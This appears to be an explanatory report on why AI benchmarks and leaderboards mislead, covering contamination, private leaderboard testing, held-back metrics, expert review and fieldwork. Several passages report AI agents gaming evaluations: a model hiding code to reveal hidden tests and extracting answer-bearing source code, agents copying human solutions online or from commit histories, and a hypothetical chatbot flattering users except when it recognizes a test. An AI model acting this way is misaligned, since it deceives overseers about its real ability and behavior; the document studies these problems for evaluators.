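A developer can raise a score much more by combining submissions than by picking the best one. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, studied this problem in competitions on Kaggle, a website where teams predict hidden labels and a public leaderboard shows each submission's score on some of them. In their attack, a team submits random guesses, keeps those that scored at least 50%, and answers each question by majority vote among them. The guesses it keeps agree with the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages. With 1,000 yes/no questions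 and 200 random submissions, the final submission would score about 60%, while the best single guess would score about 54%. Because the team has learned nothing about the subject, it would get about 50% on new questions.

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, shows a team a new score only if it beats the team's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. With a margin of 3 points and a first score of 50%, a team can see at most 16 improvements, however many submissions it makes. Blum and Hardt prove that with a suitable margin, the error in the best score shown is at most on the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3) for k submissions and n questions. Their attack on the ordinary leaderboard produces an error on the order of √(k/n), which grows far faster with the number of submissions.

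Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) explain in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* why revealing less about a hidden test keeps it more reliable. A developer who has received k yes/no answers about the test has seen one of at most 2^k possible sequences of answers. The chance that the test badly misjudges the developer's next model is therefore at most 2^k times the chance for a model chosen in advance. A test of 1,000 random questions has at most an e^(−20) chance, or about one in 500 million, of overstating the accuracy of a model chosen in advance by at least 10 points. After 20 yes/no answers, this bound rises to 0.2%. After 30, it exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing. An exact score out of 1,000 carries about as much information as ten yes/no answers, so the bound also exceeds 1 after three exact scores.

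This is a worst case, and a developer who isn't trying to exploit the scores will usually overfit much less. But it is a good reason for a release test to return only "pass" or "fail" when the developer doesn't need to know more.

Dwork and colleagues' *reusable holdout* applies the same principle to data analysis. An analyst asks whether a result from the training data also holds on the hidden data. If the two figures are close, the algorithm confirms only that they are, and if they differ, it returns an estimate with random noise added. The number of questions it can answer grows exponentially with the size of the hidden set, provided that the number of times the analyst overfits stays below a limit, which grows with the square of the set's size. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) proposes a design that can check a wider range of hypotheses, for analysts who explore on one dataset and confirm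 findings on another before publishing.

These methods may matter less in an ordinary competition than the attack suggests. Blum and Hardt used the Ladder to re-score 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle contest on photo quality, and the resulting ranking was very close to Kaggle's own because there had been little overfitting to prevent. They suggest that teams already use the leaderboard much as the Ladder would require if they only check whether their latest model is well ahead of their previous best.

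A participant can weaken the Ladder by using many accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the amount of hidden data needed to keep the error below a given level grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Blum and Hardt's alternative runs one ladder for each place on the leaderboard instead of one for each team, so extra accounts don't help.

### Replicating old tests

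Models that have been overfitted to a public test should do badly on a new version of it. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, checked this for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image-recognition tests that researchers had used intensively for almost ten years. They collected new images from the original sources and followed the original labeling instructions. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, where the drop was equal to about five years of progress.

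The drops in accuracy didn't follow the pattern expected from overfitting. Later models came after more years of tuning on the same test images, so they should have lost the most. Instead, each extra point of accuracy on the old images came with 1.1 extra points on the new ones for ImageNet and 1.7 for CIFAR-10. The best ImageNet model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, while AlexNet, a much older model, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. The ranking of the models hardly changed. Chance in which new images were drawn could account for only about 1 point of the drop, so Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder.

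Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, then traced most of the ImageNet drop to the way the replication had matched difficulty. Recht and colleagues had matched images by how often human labelers agreed that an image fit its label. These measurements were noisy, so a new image that seemed as clear as an old one was often less clear. Selecting images with this inexact measure was itself a case of regressional Goodhart. After Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues took new measurements and corrected for the bias, only 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop remained unexplained.

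Language models have more opportunity to memorize, since developers train them on web text that can include test questions and answers. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, commissioned 1,205 new problems to match GSM8k, a popular test of school mathematics. People asked to pick the one new problem out of five succeeded 21.8% of the time, barely above the 20% expected from guessing. People also solved slightly more new problems than old ones in 15 minutes, so if models scored lower on the new problems, it was unlikely to be because those problems were harder.

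Models' accuracy was up to 8 points lower on the new problems than on GSM8k. Several model families, including Microsoft's Phi and Mistral's models, did worse on the new problems at almost every size, but the leading models of the time showed almost no drop. Models that were more likely to generate GSM8k's questions tended to lose more accuracy, which suggests memorization, although the relationship was loose (r² = 0.36).

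Even the overfitted models had learned some mathematics. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without signs of overfitting, and Zhang and colleagues doubt that the company would have removed test questions from only that model's training data. They think it is more likely that a strong enough model learns to solve such problems whether or not it has seen the answers.

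### What newer tests have found

A small experiment in *CoEval* (2026) separates memorization from learning. The researchers trained a small model to memorize 200 public science questions, then compared it with GPT-4o mini, a stronger model, on those questions and on 100 new ones.

| Model | Public questions | New questions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model before training | 62.5% | 53% | 9.5 points |
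| Small model after training | 100% | 74% | 26 points |
| GPT-4o mini | 84.5% | 81% | 3.5 points |

The small model did worse on the new questions even before training, so they were probably somewhat harder for it. Subtracting that difference leaves about 16 points that *CoEval* attributes to memorization. Training also raised the model's score on the new questions by 21 points, so memorization doesn't explain the whole gain. GPT-4o mini led again on the new questions by 7 points, but with only 100 questions, that lead could easily be luck.

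*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) looked for memorized test questions in four public base models. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base then wrote other questions from the same tests, with the correct answers. It reproduced 85% of OpenBookQA and 96% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, in one case copying a typo from the original. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9% of HumanEval and no complete OpenBookQA questions.

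When the researchers marked every reproduced question wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it dropped from first to last among the four models. DeepSeek's average fell by only 1.5 points. The adjustment probably overcorrects, because a model may be able to solve a question it has also memorized. ERNIE's published scores imply that it correctly answered about 97% of the OpenBookQA questions it did not reproduce and 99% of those it did. On GSM8K, the figures were about 86% and 92%. But ERNIE may have memorized other questions without reproducing them, so only a fresh test could show how much of its lead was real.

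*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also tested agents on MaxxBench, which takes 89 programming tasks from an existing benchmark and changes their requirements or starting code. Kimi K3.1 Pro succeeded on 83.8% of attempts at the original tasks and 68.0% of attempts at the changed ones, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. Some of the drop could be because the changed tasks are harder, and these figures include no human comparison like Zhang and colleagues' to check this.

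There is more direct evidence that Kimi K3.1 Pro had absorbed hidden grading rules. One task is to harmonize a melody in the style of Bach, and a hidden test checks that each of the four voices stays within a certain range. When asked to list its instructions, the model gave all four ranges, although the instructions contained none of them. A model might guess these ranges from a music textbook, but in an earlier audit, Schaeffer and Räuker edited a task to contradict such a hidden rule, and the model kept following the old one. In the replication, an automatic judge found signs of hidden rules in 9 of 63 tasks during normal work, compared with 1 of 63 for the previous version of Kimi.

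Some benchmarks regularly add new questions that models are unlikely to have seen in training. LiveCodeBench, for instance, records when each programming problem first appeared, so an evaluator can test a model only on problems published after its training data ended. This filter is useful, but *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) warns that recent publication does not prove that a test is clean, and a new problem can closely resemble an old one. Uncheatable Eval measures how well models predict newly published text, which is easy to refresh because people are always writing more. However, a model can predict text well and still be a poor assistant, so adding new text does not make prediction a better proxy for usefulness.

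Another approach is to generate new questions automatically. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) checked generated questions for memorization by asking three leading models to fill in parts of a question that they could not work out from the rest. The models succeeded much less often than they did with questions from existing benchmarks.

Training on some tests can also raise scores on tests that a developer has left out of training. *Gaperon* (2025) deliberately trained models on benchmark test sets, and their scores on some other benchmarks rose too, by as much as 17 points on CareQA, a test of healthcare knowledge. The models may have learned useful facts, or they may have become better at taking multiple-choice tests. Reviewing their answers to real patients' questions might show which, but adding more multiple-choice questions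 wouldn't.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena gets fresh questions because its users write their own prompts. The dispute over it is about which companies get repeated attempts. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a study led by researchers at the AI company Cohere, which also competes on the leaderboard, found that some companies could test many variants privately and publish only the best. Meta tested 27 before its Llama 4 release in 2025, or 43 including those on a separate leaderboard for vision. The paper's conference version adds that the provider with 27 variants then made public a model that ranked second.

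The team tried this by submitting two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them on the leaderboard. Both scores had intervals of about 20 points either way, so the difference could easily be due to chance. A company that tests privately can benefit from this variation by discarding the lower score. With two identical copies and errors of this size, the better score would overstate the model's true score by about 6 points on average.

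It is less clear how much testing 27 variants would help. The study reports simulated gains of about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another. On the Arena's scale, a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of votes. LMArena, which runs the Arena, objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the result depends on how much the simulated variants differ, which the researchers chose arbitrarily. LMArena puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, equivalent to winning 51.6% of votes, and says it disappears as users cast new votes on the published model.

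LMArena is right that fresh votes remove the gain from luck. They work like held-back items, and in the example of 27 equal variants, they would bring the winner back to 50%. But real variants differ in how well they win votes. Two different versions of another model that the Cohere researchers submitted scored 1,059 and 1,097, and fresh votes would preserve whatever part of that difference was real. LMArena argues that any lasting boost must come from a better model, but it only has to come from a model that voters prefer. If voters are too fond of flattery or long answers, private testing helps a company find the variant that exploits this best, and fresh votes from the same kind of voter can't correct for that.

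The two sides also disagree about fairness. *The Leaderboard Illusion* calls private testing an undisclosed policy that favors a few companies, while LMArena says it published its rules in March 2024 and lets any company submit as many variants as its capacity allows. The researchers asked LMArena to publish every private score and limit each company to, for example, three variants at a time. LMArena instead planned to label a model's score "provisional" until the model had collected 2,000 fresh votes, if its developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel. This should remove most of the effect of luck on scores, but companies can still search for whatever voters like.

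Private testing also gives companies data. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that running three variants instead of one raised the share of Arena prompts that Cohere collected from 5.9% to 19.4%. Companies can train on these prompts, so even a test that changes every day gives its most active participants plenty of training data.

### Metrics that nobody is rewarded for

The longest record of held-back metrics comes from schools and hospitals. American states test pupils every year and judge schools by the results. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) tests samples of pupils in many of the same subjects but reports no individual scores, so teachers have little reason to prepare pupils for it. Koretz and Barron compared the two tests in Kentucky in the 1990s, and Klein and colleagues did the same in Texas. In both states, state test scores generally rose much faster than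 NAEP scores. Kentucky's fourth-grade reading scores, for example, rose sharply on the state test but hardly changed on NAEP.

New questions on the state tests would probably not have revealed much of this. Teachers can learn which topics and formats usually come up, and preparing pupils for them still raises scores on new questions in the same style. NAEP's questions differed in content and format, so some of the gap may reflect real learning of material that only the state tests covered. But if pupils had become much better readers, their scores on another reading test should have risen somewhat too.

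English hospitals provide a similar case. Official waiting-time figures differed from a patient survey by 21 points, according to a 2006 study by Bevan and Hood that Thomas and Uminsky cite. Auditing a fresh sample of the hospitals' own records might not have revealed the gap, because the same staff would have recorded the times in the same way. Patients gain nothing from meeting the target, though they may misremember how long they waited. They may also count time in an ambulance queue that the hospital left out, but an auditor would want to find that difference.

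The hospital comparison uses measurements from one point in time, so a constant difference in how the two measures define a wait could explain part of the gap. The NAEP comparison uses changes over several years, which removes constant differences. A chatbot company with a held-back metric should therefore start measuring before it optimizes, because it will learn more from a widening gap between ratings and follow-up calls than from the size of the gap at one time.

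AI has no comparable long record, but a few experiments have kept a metric out of training. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mixture from zero to 70%. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts in the Arena's style, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it improved little on other tasks. LMArena objects that a language model judges ArenaHard, so the result does not show that Arena scores would double. The contrast between ArenaHard and the other tasks is still informative, as was the contrast in the medical rubric experiment, where a panel without the rubric preferred the original model's answers.

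In each of these experiments, researchers ran the extra check once and then published. A developer would have to keep the check out of its decisions through many versions, which takes discipline because managers want to act when a good metric drops. The developer can investigate the drop and fix its cause without making the metric a target, but if it keeps adjusting until the metric recovers, it will need a new held-back metric.

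Held-back metrics can also be expensive and imprecise. If the company calls 400 users after each release and about half say the advice worked, each result has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points. The company could reliably detect only differences of about 7 points or more between two releases. Detecting a 2-point difference would take nearly 5,000 calls per release.

### Comparing scores after a test changes

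Rotation makes it harder to tell whether models are improving. If a new edition of a test is slightly harder than the last, every model seems to get worse, as in the ImageNet replication. Suppose the chatbot scored 70% on last year's questions and its successor scores 66% on this year's. The company can't tell which is better until it runs the old chatbot on the new questions. If the old chatbot scores 58%, the successor is 8 points better on the same questions.

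This only works if the old model is still available. *The Leaderboard Illusion* found that Chatbot Arena had effectively retired 205 of 243 public models, most without listing them as retired. The Arena's scoring system estimates how two models compare from their results against others, so removing models can break the chain of comparisons between the two.

Statistical models can help compare systems that have answered different questions. *GIM* (Patel, Rezende and McClain, 2026) used *item response theory*, which gives each AI model an ability θ and each question a difficulty b and a discrimination a, which measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. After a transformation of the scores, a model's expected result on a question is a(θ − b), plus an adjustment for how lenient the judge is. An evaluator who knows a and b for two sets of questions can put a model's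 results from either set on the same scale. But learning these values requires that some models have answered both sets or that the sets share some questions. The shared questions stay in use longest, so they are the most likely to leak.

Writing good new questions also takes a lot of work. Each of GIM's 820 problems took experts about 11 hours, so replacing only the 205 that Patel and colleagues keep private would take more than 2,200 hours. All 820 were private when the team tested the first models. If a later model does unusually well on the 615 now public, comparing its scores on the two sets could show that it has seen the public problems.

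### Trusting whoever holds the test

To test a commercial model, an evaluator normally has to send the questions to the company's servers. For this reason, ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI reasoning tests, calls the questions it uses on commercial models "semi-private". Zhang and colleagues thought companies would probably not train on the mathematics problems they sent, but kept a few more that they never sent to anyone, in case companies did. GIM relies on agreements that forbid companies to train on the data.

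Sometimes the developer has much more access than that. OpenAI paid for the creation of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and the research organization Epoch AI acknowledged in January 2025 that OpenAI could see most of the problems and their solutions. Outsiders had to take OpenAI's word that it hadn't trained on them, though access alone does not show that it did. Similarly, GIM comes from researchers at Meta, which holds the private problems and has its own models on the leaderboard.

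Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. Anyone can look for wrong answers in a public test, and experts have found many, but only the test holder can check a private one. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, acknowledges that keeping its test set private makes results harder to reproduce. Zhang and colleagues offered a sensible compromise by promising to release their problems by June 2025, or earlier if three independently developed open models reached 95% accuracy. By then the problems would be of little use as a test, but others could still use them to check the earlier results.

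*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes the norm "no leaderboard without an audit trail." Test holders would publish the results of audits and leakage checks, the unstated requirements that their tests assume, and a second score on any cleaner subset of the questions. The paper's main example is SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark that OpenAI released in August 2024. OpenAI gave it up in *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) because of contamination and flawed tests, and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. By then, developers had been citing the scores in product launches for a year and a half, so an audit trail would have been most useful much earlier. Developers also learn more about the test when a holder publishes which questions are flawed or leaked, so the holder might have to retire those questions before publishing the details.

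### Models that recognize a test

A model that has never seen a question may still recognize that it's in a test. Exam questions have a recognizable style, and a made-up company in an agent's task may have no customers and only three emails. This matters most for tests of behavior, because a model that recognizes a test of honesty can pass by being honest only during the test, while one that recognizes a mathematics exam still has to solve the problems.

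Suppose a chatbot flatters users in 10% of ordinary conversations but never when it recognizes a test. If it recognizes 80% of test conversations, the company will measure a flattery rate of 2%. Writing 1,000 new questions in the same style will make this estimate more precise, but it will still be too low. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because training on many test-like prompts could teach the chatbot to answer those prompts differently from everything else.

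Needham and colleagues reported in 2025 that leading language models could distinguish test conversations from real ones much better than chance, though not as well as people could. Kimi K3.1 Pro's recall of hidden rules is a narrower problem, because the model had apparently learned the contents of particular tests, which an evaluator can replace. When a model can recognize tests it hasn't seen before, the evaluator has to change the features that reveal a test.

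One way is to build tests from real conversations, with users' permission, so that they contain the typos, changes of subject and missing context of ordinary use. Another is to measure behavior after release, when there is no test to recognize. The follow-up phone call does this, because the company calls after the chatbot has given its advice. The call can't prevent the first harm, however, and users who liked being flattered may tell the company that the advice was excellent.

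## Expert review and fieldwork

In *qualitative review*, people examine a system's behavior directly and judge it without a fixed scoring rule. Someone who reads a conversation can see that the chatbot praised a bad plan, even if the user was delighted. *Ethnographic review* relies on sustained observation and interviews in the places where people use the system.

### From transcripts to a judgment

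What reviewers choose to read limits what they can conclude. A random sample shows roughly how common a problem is, but it has to be large to catch a rare one. If 1% of the chatbot's answers are dangerous, the company must read about 300 random answers to have a 95% chance of seeing one. It could instead read answers that are more likely to be bad, such as those that drew complaints. If 10% of these are dangerous, reading 29 gives the same chance. However, that sample wouldn't show how often ordinary users receive dangerous answers.

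Reviewers then label what they see, which social scientists call *coding*. They usually read some transcripts without preset categories, write down whatever seems odd, and group their notes into a list of codes with definitions and examples. Then they apply the list to the remaining transcripts. For example, "praises a plan before asking about it" might become a code even though nobody at the company had thought of measuring it. They need to keep revising the list, since a fixed list can miss a new failure as easily as a metric can.

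Two reviewers code the same transcripts independently to find out how much the labels depend on who assigns them. The percentage of labels on which they agree can be misleading when a label is rare. Suppose each reviewer marks 10 out of 100 answers as flattering, but only 5 answers are on both lists. They agree on 90 answers, but 85 of those are answers that neither marked. If they had picked their 10 answers at random, they would still have agreed on 82 on average. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, which here gives (90 − 82)/(100 − 82), or 0.44. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

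Finally, reviewers decide what their findings mean for the question at hand. They might reject a chatbot over one dangerous answer but tolerate a hundred clumsy ones, because they can weigh each fault by its likely consequences. A metric can do this only if somebody has set the weights in advance. This flexibility can make reviewers' judgments hard for other people to check.

### Code that passes its tests

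Software projects rely on both automatic tests and expert review, so researchers can compare the two on the same work. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, did this in its *Research Update* (2025), in which an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two open-source projects. The agent passed the developers' tests, which it couldn't see, 38% of the time. METR's staff then read 15 of its solutions and looked for wrong core logic, too few tests, missing documentation, bad formatting, and other faults such as hard-to-maintain code. They counted a solution as ready to merge into the project only if it had none of these faults.

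None of the 15 qualified, including the 4 that had passed the developers' tests. Every solution had at least three of the five kinds of fault. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each of the 4 that passed, about a third of the time the original developers had spent on an average task. Reading the runs also exposed cheating that the tests could not detect. METR excluded several runs in which the agent had found the human developer's solution online.

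Four solutions are too few to estimate a rate. Even if half of all test-passing solutions were good enough, all four would fall short one time in 16. METR's staff were also judging other people's projects, and those who run them might have decided differently.

METR (2026) therefore ran a follow-up in March. It paid four *maintainers*, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 patches by five AI models. METR mixed in 47 human patches that the projects had accepted, and did not tell the maintainers who had written each patch. The maintainers approved only 68% of the human patches, so METR divided each model's approval rate by 0.68. A model with 34% approval would therefore score 50%.

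After the adjustment, approval was still 24 percentage points below the automatic score on average, and the maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded half the time on tasks that take a person about 50 minutes when scored by the tests, but only about 8 minutes when judged by the maintainers. METR warns that such estimates are unstable because the tasks in SWE-bench Verified don't vary much in length.

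The human baseline is useful because without it, strict reviewing could be mistaken for poor work by the AI model. But the baseline comes from only 47 patches, and its 95% interval runs from about 55% to 81%, so the model with 34% approval could have an adjusted score from 42% to 62%. METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty. The adjustment also assumes that maintainers are equally strict with good patches from people and from AI. If they recognized some human patches as ones their project had already accepted, which METR considers possible, the baseline is too high and the adjusted scores are too low.

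Only a widening gap between test scores and approval would suggest that optimization is making them diverge. METR found that approval rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5 points. When METR included only models that had led the field at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, so the evidence that the gap is widening is weak. Because the agents had only one attempt, while human developers revise their work after feedback, METR doesn't claim that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable code.

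### Deciding what counts as cheating

A score that looks automatic can depend on a judgment about what happened in each run. METR's *time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that a model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure it for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than with any public model it had tested on the same setup. The model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal one task's hidden tests, and in another task it extracted source code that described the expected answer. The estimate depended heavily on how METR treated such attempts.

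| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

METR normally counts cheating as failure. This makes sense for measuring honest work, but it understates a model's ability if the model could have solved the tasks it cheated on. Counting attempts that involved cheating as successes treats cheating as skill at the task. Discarding those attempts left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

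METR considered none of the three figures robust. It judged from other benchmark results and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. This is a sound use of expert judgment. However, the benchmark results came from OpenAI, so METR's conclusion was less independent than one based on its own measurement.

### Auditing the tests themselves

Reviewers can also examine a benchmark's questions instead of a model's answers. When OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified, three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems, and OpenAI kept 500. In 2026, OpenAI re-examined 138 of these that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked every flaw they reported. The reviewers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138. The tests for one problem required a function with a particular name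 that the problem never mentioned. Another problem described one bug, but its tests checked fixes for three.

The flawed problems found in the audit make up about 16% of the whole benchmark, even though the audit left out 362 problems. Three experts had approved each flawed problem. The later reviewers had an advantage because OpenAI could use a strong model's repeated failures to decide where to look.

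Choosing problems that a model fails is a good way to find tests that are too strict. METR's maintainers mostly read patches that had passed, so they were better able to find tests that were too lenient. Reviewers who look at only one group will see mostly one kind of error. METR assumed that maintainers would reject any patch that failed the tests, after finding a valid patch among the failures for only 1 of 27 problems. OpenAI's audit is a reason to doubt this assumption. If the tests reject good patches more often than METR thought, the agents did somewhat better than METR reported.

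OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a second audit of SWE-bench Pro, after which the company withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks for closer review. AI agents investigated these, and a researcher made the final decisions, marking 200 as broken. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task, and their review identified 249 as broken. The engineers found that 9.4% of the benchmark had incomplete tests, which let unfinished work pass, while the review with AI agents found 4.1%.

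OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken, yet the best model scored 80.3%. If every broken task had been impossible, no model could have scored much above 70%, so the best model must have passed at least a third of them, perhaps because the tests were too lenient or because it had memorized unstated requirements. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the evaluation company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, which record past changes to the code.

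OpenAI's models compete on these benchmarks, so the company has an interest in which ones people trust. At least its criticism of SWE-bench Verified has outside support. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page also rates the benchmark as flawed, after a separate review.

### Research papers by AI agents

Open-ended research is harder to test automatically because it has no answer key. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, took the central questions from two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They gave each question to an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8, which had six days, $3,000 of model usage and extra computing power for experiments, and couldn't look up the original findings. The original authors, who had spent months on the same question, then reviewed the agent's paper as they would a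 conference submission.

The authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. They were impressed by the literature reviews and thought the agents' early ideas resembled their own. The agents also ran hundreds of experiments without human help. But they used small or artificial datasets and gave up on ideas too soon. One agent dropped six approaches within 14 hours, with 110 hours left, and wrote a paper arguing that no approach of that kind could work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed it, called this reasoning a "proof by example" fallacy.

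The team also read the agents' logs, because the scores alone would not have explained the failures. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after 5. Both agents could ask AI reviewers for feedback, and the reviewer built into their setup never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds. The AI reviewers found many of the faults that the human experts later raised, but listed them among many minor ones. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, which answered the criticism without making the research more useful. Because both papers were bad, the experiment can't show whether the AI reviewers could tell good research from bad or would have rejected any paper.

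Before seeing any results, twelve collaborators predicted the outcome. Their median estimate was a 30% chance that a paper would earn at least a weak accept. Most also expected the agents to get stuck on engineering problems, which did not happen. Such predictions make it easier to notice when reviewers later claim to have expected whatever they found.

The design has obvious biases. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, might have preferred their own approach, and were coauthors of the study. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into a runaway superintelligence. They released the reviews and most of the records, but withheld one agent's paper and detailed logs because the original research was still unpublished. A second run on one question, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, showed similar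 failures. This makes it less likely that one model or its software caused them, but doesn't remove the reviewers' biases.

### What fieldwork adds

Fieldwork shows what people do with a system's answers, which reviewers can't see by reading the answers alone. Fieldworkers watch people at work, ask them to explain what they are doing, and return often enough to see the system when it works badly as well as when it works well. They pay particular attention to workarounds, because an extra step that staff have invented often reveals a problem they have stopped reporting.

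A study of eye screening in Thailand remains a standard example, although it predates today's language models. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics using a Google system. The system detected diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, from photographs of the retina. The fieldwork ran alongside a conventional study of the system's accuracy.

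The system had done very well in the laboratory, but its developers had designed it to reject unclear images. Nurses scanned dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and *MIT Technology Review* reported that the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. Clinics told patients whose images were rejected to visit a specialist elsewhere on another day, which was a burden for people who had no car or could not easily take time off work. Some nurses spent time retaking or editing the photographs. The system also had to upload each image, and in one clinic with a slow connection, staff screened only 10 patients in the first two hours.

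An accuracy figure would not capture most of these problems. Suppose a system is right about 95% of the images it accepts but rejects 21%. Only about 75% of patients then get a correct result that day. A later study across several Thai sites, described in the trade journal Retinal Physician, suggests that the high accuracy was also real. Such a system matched specialists there, while clinics had 8% to 39% of images rejected. Once fieldworkers have pointed out the problem, a developer can measure rejections and extra journeys, so good fieldwork often leads to better metrics.

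The nurses also hoped to learn from the system and to use its results to convince doctors who dismissed their readings. "They don't believe us," one nurse told Beede and colleagues. A developer who knew only that the system was for detecting disease would not have thought to measure whether it improved a nurse's standing with doctors. Google employees carried out this study of a Google product. Google's *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* describes the work as a partnership with Thailand's health ministry. The unflattering findings are some reassurance that the company's interest didn't decide the result.

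*AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It* describes how the researcher Madeleine Elish spent days shadowing and interviewing staff at Duke University's hospital to study a system that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The system sent alerts to nurses, who informed doctors. In *Repairing Innovation* (2020), Elish and Elizabeth Anne Watkins described the skill nurses needed to bring alerts to busy doctors without antagonizing them. A hospital that copied the algorithm but not this unrecorded work might get the same accuracy but worse care. In *The Human Body is a Black Box* (2019), Sendak, Elish and colleagues argue that making a model's reasoning easier to interpret does only a limited amount to achieve accountability in practice.

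### Language models at work

Field studies of language models have begun to combine observation with outcomes that others can check. Korom and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied a tool that warned clinicians in Nairobi about possible errors. They compared 39,849 patient visits in 15 clinics, by clinicians with and without the tool. Independent physicians who reviewed visits found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had it. The benefit depended on fitting the tool into the clinicians' routine and actively encouraging them to use it, so nobody could have predicted it from the model's score on a medical exam. OpenAI and the clinics' operator ran the study together, and both had an interest in a good result.

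All the clinicians who answered a survey thought the tool had improved their care, and the physicians' reviews support that view. But people can be wrong about their own work. In early 2025, METR ran an experiment with 16 experienced software developers, randomly deciding for each of 246 tasks whether they could use AI. The developers took 19% longer with AI but afterward believed it had made them about 20% faster, so interviews alone would have produced the wrong answer. Those tools are now old, but the mistake is a good reason to compare what people report with a measure they don't control.

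Interviews are better at discovering effects that nobody was measuring. Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 for *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* (2025). Some said they now asked the company's model, Claude, questions they would once have asked a colleague, and they worried about mentoring. Others feared losing the skills they needed to check Claude's work. A count of completed tasks could rise for years while both problems got worse. However, employees of an AI company are unusual users and may hesitate to criticize its main product.

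### How often reviewers disagree

In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS tested its reviewers by sending the same papers to two separate committees. According to a summary by Kirgis and colleagues, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a rerun. Suppose each committee accepts 25 of 100 papers, and the other rejects half of those (12 or 13). They then disagree on 25 papers, while committees choosing at random would disagree on 37 or 38. Kappa (agreement corrected for chance) is therefore about 0.33, which is low for decisions that can affect careers.

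In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), Cortes and Lawrence estimated that half of the variation in the 2014 scores was subjective. Higher scores were associated with more citations later among rejected papers, but not among accepted ones. They concluded that the process was good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. This makes the rejections of the AI-written papers more credible, since both reviewers scored them near the bottom of the scale. It also suggests that a single enthusiastic review of an AI-written paper would be weak evidence of its quality.

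Averaging scores from more reviewers reduces the subjective part of the result if the reviewers' tastes are independent. If half of the variation in one reviewer's scores is subjective, the subjective share falls to a quarter for the average of three reviewers and to 14% for six. Tastes that reviewers share, such as a liking for confident prose, don't average out, and neither do errors that automated judges share.

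More reviewers also cost more. OpenAI's original selection and two audits of programming problems required more than 7,000 individual reviews, counting only the minimum number of reviewers per problem. The cost of reviewing a benchmark can be spread over many models, but a company that changes its chatbot every week would have to keep paying. Most teams respond by reading less, which is why Kirgis and colleagues could study only two papers.

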